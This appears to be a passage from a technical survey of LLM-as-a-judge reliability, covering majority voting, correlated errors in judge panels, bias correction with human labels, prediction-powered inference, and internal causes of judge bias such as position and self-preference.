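Taking a majority vote over repeated runs makes a judge's usual verdict more consistent, whether or not that verdict is correct. Suppose a judge picks answer A in 60% of its runs on a particular pair. A majority vote over 11 independent runs picks A 75% of the time, and a vote over 51 runs picks it about 93% of the time. If A is the better answer, the 51-run vote cuts the error rate from 40% to about 7%, but if B is better, it raises the error rate from 60% to about 93%.

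Yagubyan measured how many runs this takes. He drew random samples from the 50 runs on each question and checked how often the majority in the sample matched the majority of all 50. On average across the questions, a single run matched 86.6% of the time, and it took about 3 runs to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%. On the 14 questions where the judges rarely changed their verdicts, 3 runs were enough for 95%. On the other 15 questions, it took 15 runs to reach 90%, and 50 runs were not enough for 95%.

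On two of those harder questions, GPT-4o-mini gave its most common verdict in only 27 of 50 runs, so another 50 runs could easily produce a different majority. More runs help little in such cases, and it would be more honest to record that the judge has no clear preference.

Yagubyan also converts his 13.6% flip rate into a "noise budget", in which a 100-question benchmark has about 14 incorrect outcomes after one run and about 5 after a vote over 11 runs. He counts an outcome as incorrect if it differs from the judge's own usual verdict. He had no correct answers to compare with, so these figures don't measure accuracy. Because he shuffled the answer order between runs, the vote also averages out some position bias, as order swapping does. It would not remove a preference for length or for a particular style.

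Repetition helps with pointwise scores too. Based on Yagubyan's data, a single score has a margin of error of about 1.2 points on the 10-point scale, and averaging nine scores would reduce that to 0.4. It would take about 21 scores for each answer to bring the margin on the difference between two answers down to 0.36, the larger of the two average gaps he found.

Setting the temperature to zero makes verdicts more consistent without the expense of repeated runs. It cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. But verdicts can become more repeatable without becoming more accurate, as *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found with three open models. Each model judged every item three times. On MT-Bench, Qwen 3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of comparisons.

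They tested the remedies on SummaC, a benchmark in which the judge decides whether a summary is faithful to an article. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised balanced accuracy from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen 3, from 69.8% to 72.3% for a DeepSeek model and from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama 3.1. Turning off the randomness gave 79.2%, 69.3% and 58.4% respectively, about the same as a single ordinary run.

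Averaging sometimes helps much more. In Lail and Markham's tests, averaging eight scores raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on maths questions by almost 14 points, probably in large part because averages tie much less often than single whole-number ratings.

Voting helps less when a judge tends to repeat the same mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured this tendency by sampling the same judge several times at a temperature of 0.7 and correlating its errors. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated from one sample to the next, and 1 means the judge gets the same items wrong every time. On LLMBar, the set of pairs in which the worse answer has some superficial appeal, the correlation was between 0.944 and 0.972 for the Qwen3 judges and between 0.664 and 0.706 for the MiniMax judges.

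Voting therefore changed very little. Qwen3-1.7B was right on 46.3% of pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. When Yang and colleagues predicted a jury's accuracy by assuming independent errors, their predictions were typically off by 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM, another set of pairwise judgements. Predictions that allowed for the measured correlation were off by only 0.8 and 0.4 points. The judges repeated almost all of their errors from one run to the next, so more runs could not correct them.

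### How many votes a panel is worth

A panel of different models should do better if the models make different mistakes. As with errors on rubric items, the correlation determines how much of the error cancels out. If each vote has variance σ² and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, the average of n votes has a variance of

(σ² / n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

The average of m independent votes would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

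effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation r between judges' errors is 0, nine judges count as nine independent votes. If r is 0.44, they count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about 2. Adding more judges with the same correlation can never raise this number above 1/r, which is about 2.3. The formula describes the random error in the panel's average. It doesn't predict the panel's accuracy, which also depends on how good each judge is.

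The correlation of 0.44 was measured on 1,000 pairs from RewardBench in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which used a panel of nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper's main test used MNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the judge decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct.

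On 1,000 MNLI items, the average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth only 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, while Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same individual error rates predicted about 94%.

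The panel did no better than its best member, except by a negligible 0.2 points on MNLI.

| Test | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Prediction for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (same task, other sentences) | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing the likelier explanation) | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

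Comparing the panel with its best judge is a demanding test, because finding that judge requires labelled items. Kohli's published error rates give the nine judges an average accuracy of 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel beat its average member by 4.5 points. A team with no labels can therefore still gain from a panel, though a team with some labels may do better to use them to find the best judge.

Changing the prompt did not make the judges more independent. With the prompt reworded or the order of the labels reversed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.15 to 2.18 independent votes. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced that number to 1.94 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The correlation averaged 0.39 for pairs from different companies, compared with about 0.44 for pairs from the same company. The highest correlation,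 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI by 0.2 points.

Some of this shared error may come from the labels. If 55 people out of 100 call a sentence neutral and 45 call it a contradiction, nine judges that answer "contradiction" are all marked wrong, although nearly half the people agree with them. Only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items had a label that at least 80 of the 100 people agreed on. On those items, the panel was worth 2.67 independent votes. Disputed labels therefore explain part of the correlation, but most of it remains on items where people largely agree.

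The correlation also varies with the task. Peng and colleagues found that pairs of strong models shared only 16% to 21% of their errors on carefully checked rubric items. Kohli's judges all date from 2025 or earlier, and his tests all offer two or three fixed answers, so a panel of newer models checking long reports could be worth more than two votes. A team can use the formula to estimate its own panel's worth from a few hundred labelled items, since Kohli's estimate had stabilized by about 200.

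### Panels compared with human voters

Many teams without human labels check a result by repeating the evaluation with a judge from another company. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested that check on 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the verdicts, but dropped a planned sixth judge for practical reasons after seeing some results. The remaining judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Han and Kim gave each judge every pair of answers in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as a tie.

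The judges' agreement with the human voters was low, with a median kappa of 0.22 and a range from 0.05 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.30 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. This is partly because Han and Kim kept only human votes that picked a winner but let the judges call ties, so every tie counted as a disagreement. When the judges named a winner, they agreed with the voter roughly 54% to 70% of the time, as estimated from the kappas and tie rates.

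A judge can disagree with many individual votes and still rank systems correctly, because the disagreements may cancel over thousands of comparisons. Han and Kim measured this with Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The nine systems in the test make 36 pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each scored 0.89, with only 2 pairs reversed. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each scored 0.67, with 6 reversed, and GPT-6 Luna scored 0.17, with 15 reversed.

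Han and Kim had predicted a median above 0.8, but it was 0.67. The majority vote of all five judges reached 0.78, again above the median judge but below the best one. GPT-6 Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, so its poor result may reflect that setting rather than the model. The two larger Claude models also matched the voters less well than the cheaper Haiku did. This may be because their verdicts depend more on correctness and less on presentation than those of casual voters, but Han and Kim did not test that explanation.

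In their data, voters had a clear preference on 23 pairs of systems. Haiku and Flash-Lite each needed only 25 verdicts per pair to reproduce that preference reliably on 22 of them, while it took 50 or more human votes on 8 pairs. A verdict from a well-matched judge was therefore less noisy than a single human vote. But even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, Sonnet failed to reproduce the voters' preference reliably on 6 pairs, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16.

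Consistent leanings explain much of this failure. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, Luna scored Anthropic's systems 0.245 higher on average than the voters did. All five judges scored the systems from Mistral and Alibaba lower than the voters did, so a panel of these five could not cancel that leaning. The voters, rather than the judges, may have been wrong about those systems, since the comparison shows only that their preferences differ.

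Repeating a result with a second company's judge removed most of one bad judge's errors. On the 23 clear pairs, Luna reached a statistically significant conclusion on 14 and was right on 7. When Han and Kim required Haiku to agree, 7 of the 8 remaining conclusions were right, but the other 15 pairs had no conclusion. Haiku and Flash-Lite were each right on 22 of 23 and wrong about the same pair, so requiring them to agree changed nothing. Without human labels, a team could not tell which of these two cases applied to its own judges.

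Han and Kim then checked whether the judges from the three companies (Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite) tended to disagree with the voter on the same comparisons. In the 2,351 comparisons where all three named a winner, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time, whereas 3.5% would be expected if their disagreements were independent.

This looks like the shared error that Kohli found, but Han and Kim don't call it that, because each comparison has only one vote from one user. If three judges always picked the better answer, and users picked the worse one 15% of the time through haste or unusual taste, all three judges would disagree with the user on 15% of comparisons. Multiplying their separate disagreement rates would predict only 0.3%. The disagreements would be almost perfectly correlated even though no judge made an error.

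Two of their results suggest that such votes account for a good part of the 15.8%. The three judges shared only one wrong conclusion on the 23 clear pairs of systems, where odd votes average out. They were also less likely to all disagree with the voter when voters overall had a stronger preference between the two systems. Neither result rules out a shared bias. Collecting several votes on each comparison would help, because a single odd vote would then stand out.

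The same uncertainty affects a September 2026 analysis by the team that runs Arena, which Han and Kim summarise. Twelve models judged 1,460 English comparisons from 2026, and they agreed with one another far more often than with the voters. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Unanimous judges are therefore a poor guide to what a particular user will prefer. They could still be a good guide to which answer is better, if many votes were careless or the users rewarded something other than quality.

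### Correcting a rate with known errors

Human labels make it possible to measure a judge's bias and subtract it. Suppose a judge reads a model's responses and flags 30% of them as harmful. The judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless responses that it leaves alone. If π is the true share of harmful responses, then

flagged share = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

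Solving for π gives

π = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.80, the true share of harmful responses is 0.10 / 0.50, or 20%. Out of 100 responses, 20 are harmful and the judge flags 14 of them. It also flags 16 of the 80 harmless ones, which makes 30 flags, more than half of them false alarms.

The result depends heavily on the error rates. If the specificity is really 0.75 instead of 0.80, the true share is 0.05 / 0.45, or about 11%, just over half the earlier estimate. Estimating a specificity of 0.80 to within five points takes about 250 responses that people have confirmed as harmless. With only 100, the margin of error is about eight points, so the specificity could be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.88 and the true share from 5% to 31%, even if the sensitivity is known exactly. If sensitivity and specificity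 add up to 1, the formula divides by zero, because the judge flags harmful and harmless responses equally often and its flags carry no information.

Without the correction, the judge also distorts comparisons between models. If 60 of every 100 responses from another model are harmful, the same judge flags 42 of those 60 and 8 of the 40 harmless ones, or 50% in all. It makes the safer model look 10 points worse than it is and the more dangerous one 10 points better, so the true gap of 40 points appears to be only 20. The formula recovers the true gap only if the judge's error rates are the same for both models.

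*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) describes an extreme case. A judge answers a set of yes-or-no questions itself and marks other models as correct when they give the same answer. Suppose the models under test get every question right that the judge gets right, and also some that it gets wrong. The judge marks each of those extra correct answers as an error because it differs from its own. The best model gives the most of these answers, so it ranks last.

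The effect is milder with real models, but still large. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to grade the ten best models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by comparing their answers with its own. Llama answered 79% of the questions correctly, but the ranking it produced differed greatly from the true one.

High agreement with human labels doesn't protect against this. If a judge agrees with the truth on 85% of items, all of its errors could go in one direction, making a model's score up to 15 points too high or too low. The direction could also differ between models, so in the worst case only a difference of more than 30 points would guarantee the right order. Real judges will usually do better than this, but the agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell by how much.

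### How many human labels a judge can save

A more direct correction doesn't need the error rates to be the same for every model. In a method known as prediction-powered inference, the judge scores a large number of the model's responses, and people label a small random sample of responses that the judge has also scored. The estimate is

(average judge score on the unlabelled responses) + (average of human label minus judge score on the labelled ones)

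If the judge flags 30% of all responses, and its rate on the labelled sample is 10 percentage points higher than people's, the corrected estimate is 20%. Subtracting that difference removes the judge's average bias for the model under test, whatever caused it. Each new model needs its own labels, because the bias may differ.

However, estimating the bias introduces random error. In the example above, 200 human labels alone would estimate the 20% rate to within about 5.5 points either way. Adding the judge in this simple form widens the margin to about 6.4 points, even with unlimited verdicts, because the difference between the judge's verdict and the human label varies more from one response to the next than the human label does. A refined version of the method weights the judge's verdicts according to their accuracy. It narrows the margin to 5.0 points, which would take about 247 human labels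 without a judge, so thousands of verdicts add only as much precision as about 47 more labels.

For yes-or-no scores, Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method can beat the refined version, as long as it uses only the scores themselves and the labelled responses are a random sample. With unlimited verdicts, the judge multiplies the value of the human labels by

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. In the example, ρ² is 0.19, so each label is worth about 1.24.

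Their main theorem limits this gain for the newest models. Let b be the share of items on which the tested model truly succeeds, and let AG be the share on which the judge's verdict about that model is correct. If

0.5 ≤ AG ≤ b

then ρ² is at most 0.5, and no unbiased method can make the labels worth more than twice their number. The example meets this condition. The model's responses are harmless 80% of the time, and the judge classifies 78% of them correctly.

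The condition describes a judge that is no better at judging than the tested model is at the task. This plausibly fits an older model grading a newer one on a task that is about as hard to check as to do. If checking is easier, the limit rises, for instance from two to four when the judge makes half as many mistakes as the tested model.

The saving can therefore be large on tasks that the judge does well. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 94.7% accurate on Peng and colleagues' research reports. If that accuracy held equally for items that a report meets and items that it doesn't, and a new system met 60% of them, each human label combined with the judge's verdicts would be worth nearly five labels used alone. The theorem is no reason to avoid LLM judges on such tasks. It applies to the hardest evaluations, where human labels are also the most expensive.

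The measured gains were mostly below the limit. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, no human label was worth more than two for any of the six models tested. On MMLU, a label was worth more than two only when strong judges graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. The gain was larger when the judge gave a probability instead of a yes or no, and it then slightly exceeded two when Llama 3.1 405B graded Llama 3 70B. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current judges, but the theorem doesn't depend on the model's generation.

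### Telling harshness from favouritism

A single corrected average doesn't show how a judge's scores differ from human ones. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, propose a regression model that estimates the effect of the grader and the quality of the tested models at the same time. In its simplest form, it assumes that every grade from 1 to 10 comes from a hidden continuous score:

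hidden score = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model

The grader variable is +1 for the LLM judge and −1 for the human, so the judge's scores differ from the human's by 2β₁. The model variable works the same way for two models, A and B. The regression also estimates the cutpoints that divide the hidden scale into the ten grades, so the step from 8 to 9 can be larger than the step from 5 to 6. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect rather than a single estimate.

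A judge that is equally harsh to every model does little to distort a ranking, but one that favours particular models can reverse it. Suppose the human's average grades are 8 for model A and 7 for model B, and the judge's are 7 and 5. The judge is 1.5 points harsher overall, but it also puts the models 2 points apart, while the human puts them 1 point apart. Dubois and colleagues capture that extra point in favour of A by adding a separate term for each combination of grader and model. If the judge belongs to the same family as model A, a positive term for that combination is a sign of self-preference. Other terms can test whether a judge favours longer answers or treats particular questions differently.

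With several people and several judges, the regression estimates each grader's harshness and the average harshness of each group. A grader who has scored only a few responses gets an estimate closer to the group's average, which keeps a few unusual grades from having too much influence.

The approach can also explain a poor agreement score. In one example from Dubois and colleagues, agreement between graders was below zero, which is worse than chance. It was much higher when they recalculated it after removing each grader's average harshness from the predicted scores. The graders had mostly agreed about which responses were better but differed in how generous they were. A team that looked only at the original score might have abandoned a judge that just needed a fixed adjustment. If agreement had stayed low after the adjustment, the cause would have been random error or a more complicated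 bias.

All of these examples use simulated data, in which the researchers chose the biases. They show that the regression can recover such patterns, but not how well it works on real judges, whose biases may not fit a few simple terms. The regression also finds only the effects that researchers include in it.

The regression compares graders with one another, so it cannot detect an error that they all make. If people and judges both overrate a fluent but wrong answer, the regression treats the answer's high score as evidence of quality. Prediction-powered inference and the formula for known error rates have the same weakness, because both treat the human labels as the truth. Bowkis and colleagues describe alignment research in which human judgement may be systematically wrong. In that case, more labels of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

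## Causes inside the judge model

Voting, panels and human labels correct a judge's verdicts afterwards but do not change what causes its errors. Premise three holds that the errors left after better prompting have causes that a prompt does not alter. Researchers have proposed five causes inside the model. The judge may be unable to solve the problem it grades, it may favour text that is familiar to it, or the way it reads may favour an answer in one position. Its training may also have taught it to mistake style for quality, and its internal judgement may be better than the one it states. Finding such a cause in a model's weights would not prove the premise, because a prompt can sometimes offset the cause.

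A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list in dozens of successive layers. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from these numbers, such as which answer people preferred. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but this is only a correlation. To show that something affects the verdict, researchers have to change the input, the weights or the activations and see whether the verdict changes. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) ran both kinds of test on dozens of open models. They treat whether the judge used the information to reach its own verdict as a separate question, and do not claim to have shown that it did.

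### Problems the judge cannot solve

A judge that cannot tell whether a proof is valid has to rely on something else, such as how confident the proof sounds. In the best-known intervention, Zheng and colleagues removed most of GPT-4's errors in grading mathematics by giving it a reference answer. This should happen if GPT-4 did not know the solution, but it could also happen if GPT-4 was able to solve the questions but followed a wrong solution after reading it.

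Newer evidence from Mukherjee and Sitaram is correlational. They ran 50 open models on JudgeBench, the benchmark of objectively correct answers, and averaged each judge's verdicts over both orders. The verdicts were right on 54.5% of pairs, and a probe trained on the judges' activations on 54.8%. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better on the surface, the same kind of probe beat the verdicts by 39 points. The judges' activations apparently contained useful information about the LLMBar pairs that the verdicts didn't reflect, but very little about the JudgeBench pairs.

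If missing knowledge is the cause, a prompt should help only when it supplies the knowledge or gives the model room to work it out. The main objection to this explanation is that a judge may be able to work out what it seems not to know. In Subramanian's tests, reasoning greatly improved a small judge's score on JudgeBench, so such a judge can solve many problems that it gets wrong when it answers at once. Mukherjee and Sitaram took each verdict directly from the model's probabilities for the verdict words, so their result shows only what the judges had worked out by that point. Some of them might have worked out more with further steps.

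### Familiar text

A language model writes by choosing words it assigns a high probability, so its own answers are unusually predictable to it. If it also scores predictable text more highly, it will favour its own answers even if it cannot recognise them as its own. Some link between predictability and quality is reasonable, since Murugadoss and colleagues found that predictability matched human ratings of writing better than the scores models gave when prompted. This correlation does not show that judges rely on predictability.

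Judges may also recognise their own writing. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites Panickssery and colleagues (2024) as the influential early evidence, having found that models can recognise their own outputs and tend to select them. However, how often a judge chooses its own answer depends on quality as well as bias, because a strong model's answers may be better.

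Yang, Hu and colleagues tried to separate the two. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. For a question about cleaning a showerhead, for instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both suggested soaking it in a bag of vinegar, and their answers scored 9.25 and 9.375. Each of the twenty models then judged such pairs in both orders. The measure is

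self-preference = (share of pairs on which the judge picks its own answer in both orders) − (share of pairs from other models on which it picks a designated answer in both orders)

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer on 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a self-preference of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own on 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%, a self-preference of −0.229. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, and nine significantly favoured other models' answers. Those nine results are hard to explain if judges simply like familiar text.

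More capable judges did not show less self-preference. In the published figures for the twenty models, the correlation between self-preference and the ability to pick the clearly better of two answers is only about 0.17, too small to distinguish from zero. Some of the ability scores look unreliable, though. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking are strong reasoning models, but they picked the clearly better answer just 55% and 51% of the time, which suggests they had trouble with the required single-letter reply.

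The "equally good" pairs also contain real differences in quality, because the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when they rated the same answer. More importantly, the baseline does not remove the effect of a style preference, although Yang, Hu and colleagues say it does. Suppose LongCat favours answers with headings and also writes more headings than its rivals. It will choose its own answers more often, but its baseline will stay the same because the baseline doesn't include LongCat's answers. LongCat's preference for headings would then be counted as self-preference.

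In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared judges with three other language models that served as "gold" judges. They found that the style of the answers and the judge's post-training data both influence self-preference, and that either can help to reduce it. Self-preference is therefore plausibly due in part to an ordinary preference for certain styles.

Prompting can also reduce the bias. Yang, Hu and colleagues took four models with high self-preference and had them pick the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won on most of these criteria won overall. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, but it fell by 69.9% in LongCat, so the average drop in the other three was only about 10% to 19%, depending on how the overall figure was calculated. Asking for an explanation before the verdict sometimes raised the bias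 slightly.

### Reading order and answer labels

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, trace position bias to two components of nearly all modern language models. The first is causal attention. When a model processes a word, it draws information from the words before it and gives each a weight. For word i and an earlier word j, the weight is

exp(s_ij) / Σ exp(s_im), summed over every word m up to and including i

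where s_ij measures how relevant word j is to word i. The sum stops at word i because no word can draw on later ones. The model therefore processes the first answer without any information from the second, but it processes the second with the first already in view.

The second component is the position embedding, which makes s_ij depend on how far apart the two words are. *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025) reports that attention weights tend to decline with distance, which favours recent text, but that the first few words of a prompt attract far more attention than their content warrants. The activations also carry information about position from layer to layer. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) reports that changing causal attention in early layers altered the attention pattern in later ones. This evidence comes from an intervention,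 but the task was finding an item in a list rather than judging answers.

A small model of the verdict shows how such a push changes it. Let a be the judge's evidence that answer A is better than answer B, in log-odds, and let b be the push towards whichever answer comes first. The judge then favours A

- when A comes first, if a + b > 0
- when B comes first, if a − b > 0

The verdict depends on the order exactly when a is smaller in size than b. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the judge gives A a 67% chance of being better when A comes first and 43% when it comes second. If a is 2 and b is still 0.5, the judge favours A in both orders. This is why Brocai and Becker found most of the position bias in close pairs.

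Wang and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the attention mechanism, without retraining the model. They let the competing texts attend to each other in both directions and arranged them by the model's attention values instead of their order in the prompt. This change would remove the effect of prompt order whatever had caused the bias, so the bias disappearing is only weak evidence for their explanation. Performance also improved on judging and several other tasks, which is more informative.

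Answer labels can also introduce bias. *UniBias* (2024) identified components of Llama 2 7B that consistently favour one option regardless of the correct answer, and found a general bias towards "A". In the forum post on film reviews, the same model leaned towards "(B)", so the favoured letter apparently depends on the task.

Some reported position bias comes from how researchers read the verdict. They usually let the judge write its reply and then look for the decision. Another method, which takes less compute, compares the probabilities of the two labels, such as X and Y, as the first word of the reply, even if the judge would have begun with something else. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, compared the two methods on five small open judges. On 924 pairs, all from Qwen3 judges on JudgeBench, the judge would not have begun with a label in both orders.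 Swapping the answers in those pairs reversed the first-word verdict 89.7% of the time, against 47.5% for the written verdict. In 827 of the 829 first-word reversals, the verdict was for whichever answer came first.

A judge that has not settled on a verdict can appear to have a very strong position bias. Reading probabilities instead of written verdicts changed accuracy by less than one point in seven of ten tests, so checking accuracy alone would miss the problem. The wording also mattered, since changing the labels from X and Y to 1 and 2 raised the share of pairs on which Qwen3-8B began with a label from 50.6% to 67.6%. The decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested also return probabilities without writing anything, which might explain some of their position bias. But the written verdicts still reversed on nearly half of the 924 pairs, so reading probabilities explains only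 part of the effect.

The same group found that a judge's activations can be used to predict whether swapping the answers will change its verdict. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) recorded the activations of four small judges just before the verdict and trained probes on them to make this prediction. Given one answer pair whose verdict reversed and one whose verdict did not, the probes rated the first as more likely to reverse between 62% and 85% of the time, depending on the judge. Predictions from the judge's stated confidence, its label probabilities, the answers' lengths and its first choice were right between 51% and 78% of the time. The probes also worked on MT-Bench without retraining.

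This evidence is correlational, and the probe may mostly detect indecision. The judges were right on 60% to 69% of the pairs where the verdict did not reverse, but on only 47% to 51% of those where it did. Position seems to decide the verdict largely when the judge lacks the knowledge to answer correctly, so missing knowledge would also be a partial cause of position bias.

The mechanism should also affect pointwise judges, whose prompts list the possible scores. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found that judges favour scores at particular places in that list, and that the order of the criteria also changes the scores. Averaging over a few random orders reduced the error for most models, but agreement with people improved mainly for judges with a strong bias.

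Telling a judge to ignore order does not change how its attention works, so it should help less than showing it both orders. Prompts can still increase or reduce position bias. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that in pairwise tests, leaving out step-by-step reasoning always reduced the most extreme order effects but sometimes increased the average one. When judges ranked a whole list, the opposite held, and position bias was lowest when they compared pairs first.

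The strength of position bias varies widely between judges. On the same news summaries, *BayesJudge* reported a position effect of −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, where 0 means no effect. If nearly all models share causal attention and position embeddings, these parts of the architecture cannot explain such differences by themselves. They make position bias possible, and training presumably determines its strength and direction.

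### Style learned from preference training

Developers usually finish training a language model by using human preferences. People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people often choose a polished answer over a plain and more accurate one, the language model may also favor polished answers when it acts as a judge.

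*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing this. Four judges scored models on five criteria and gave an overall preference, using the difficult questions of Arena-Hard-Auto. Across the tested models, the style score had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall score, compared with 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness. Style could correlate this strongly with the overall score even if it did not drive the verdicts, because better models tend to improve in several ways at once.

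They also edited the answers of the highest-scoring model, a version of Llama 3 8B, and had GPT-4o-mini judge the results. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%, compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. These edits to the input show that tone can affect a judge's score far more than an error does. But sarcasm affects every sentence of an answer, while the error affects only one fact. GPT-4o-mini may also have missed many of the errors, in which case the small drop would come from missing knowledge and not a preference for style.

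Neither test changed the judge's training, so the claim that preference training causes the bias is plausible but unproven. Differences between older and newer judges also complicate the claim. Lukassen and colleagues found that the judges of 2026 penalise padding and invented citations, which some older judges had rewarded. Preference training on different data could have produced both results, but then nobody can use this explanation to predict how a particular judge will behave without examining its training data.

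If a judge gives style too much weight, clearer criteria might correct this. With the rubrics by Liu and colleagues, a small judge with no extra training did well even on pairs in which the worse answer was more elaborate. A prompt that lists the right things to check may therefore overcome a preference acquired in training.

### A better judgement inside than in the answer

Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar. The judges' verdicts were right on 45.6% of pairs, which is worse than guessing, while a probe that read the same judges' activations was right on 84.6%. The researchers trained the probe on human labels for part of the benchmark and tested it on the rest. The table shows six of their eight benchmarks. HH-RLHF is a set of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers.

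| Benchmark | Prediction from length alone | Verdict, averaged over both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial part | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

The probe helped most where the length of the answers predicted the human label, so it may have learned only that shorter answers win on LLMBar. To check this, Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features before training it. The probe then scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they shuffled the labels. About three fifths of its 39-point advantage over the verdicts therefore did not depend on those features.

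A probe failed when applied to a new benchmark without new labels, with a drop of 0.29. It should have worked there if the judge's activations encoded a general sense of which answer is better. Probes trained on other judges and applied to a new one raised accuracy by 8 points on LLMBar but slightly lowered it on JudgeBench and RewardBench 2. On two tests in which judges scored a single answer against a rubric, the activations predicted human scores no better than the judges' stated scores did. The probes seem to combine clues that work on one benchmark, which is a weaker finding than evidence that the judge encodes a correct verdict its output doesn't reflect.

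*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model's answer could differ from its internal judgement because the model computes one judgement in its middle and later layers, then passes it through separate components for ratings and for yes-or-no answers. In one of the paper's examples, Gemma 3 12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

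To find these components, the researchers used pairs of prompts that should receive different ratings. They ran the model on one prompt, replaced the activations along a few internal connections with those from the other, and measured how much of the difference in rating this recovered. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, replacing activations along 200 connections or fewer recovered nearly all of the difference. In Gemma 3 12B, they analysed 17 attention heads, which are components that move information between words. Three contributed to both ratings and classifications, nine only to ratings, and five only to classifications.

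They also switched off the shared part, which destroyed the models' ability to judge. In four of the five models, this did no more damage to factual knowledge than switching off random components of the same kind. However, most of the tasks used single sentences or short reviews, and the method recovered almost nothing for Gemma 3 12B on RewardBench, the task closest to ordinary LLM judging.

If the account is right, changing the answer format can change the verdict even when the underlying judgement stays the same, much as Padolsey's sexism scores changed between numbers and letters. The underlying judgement could still be wrong.

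### Training the judge differently

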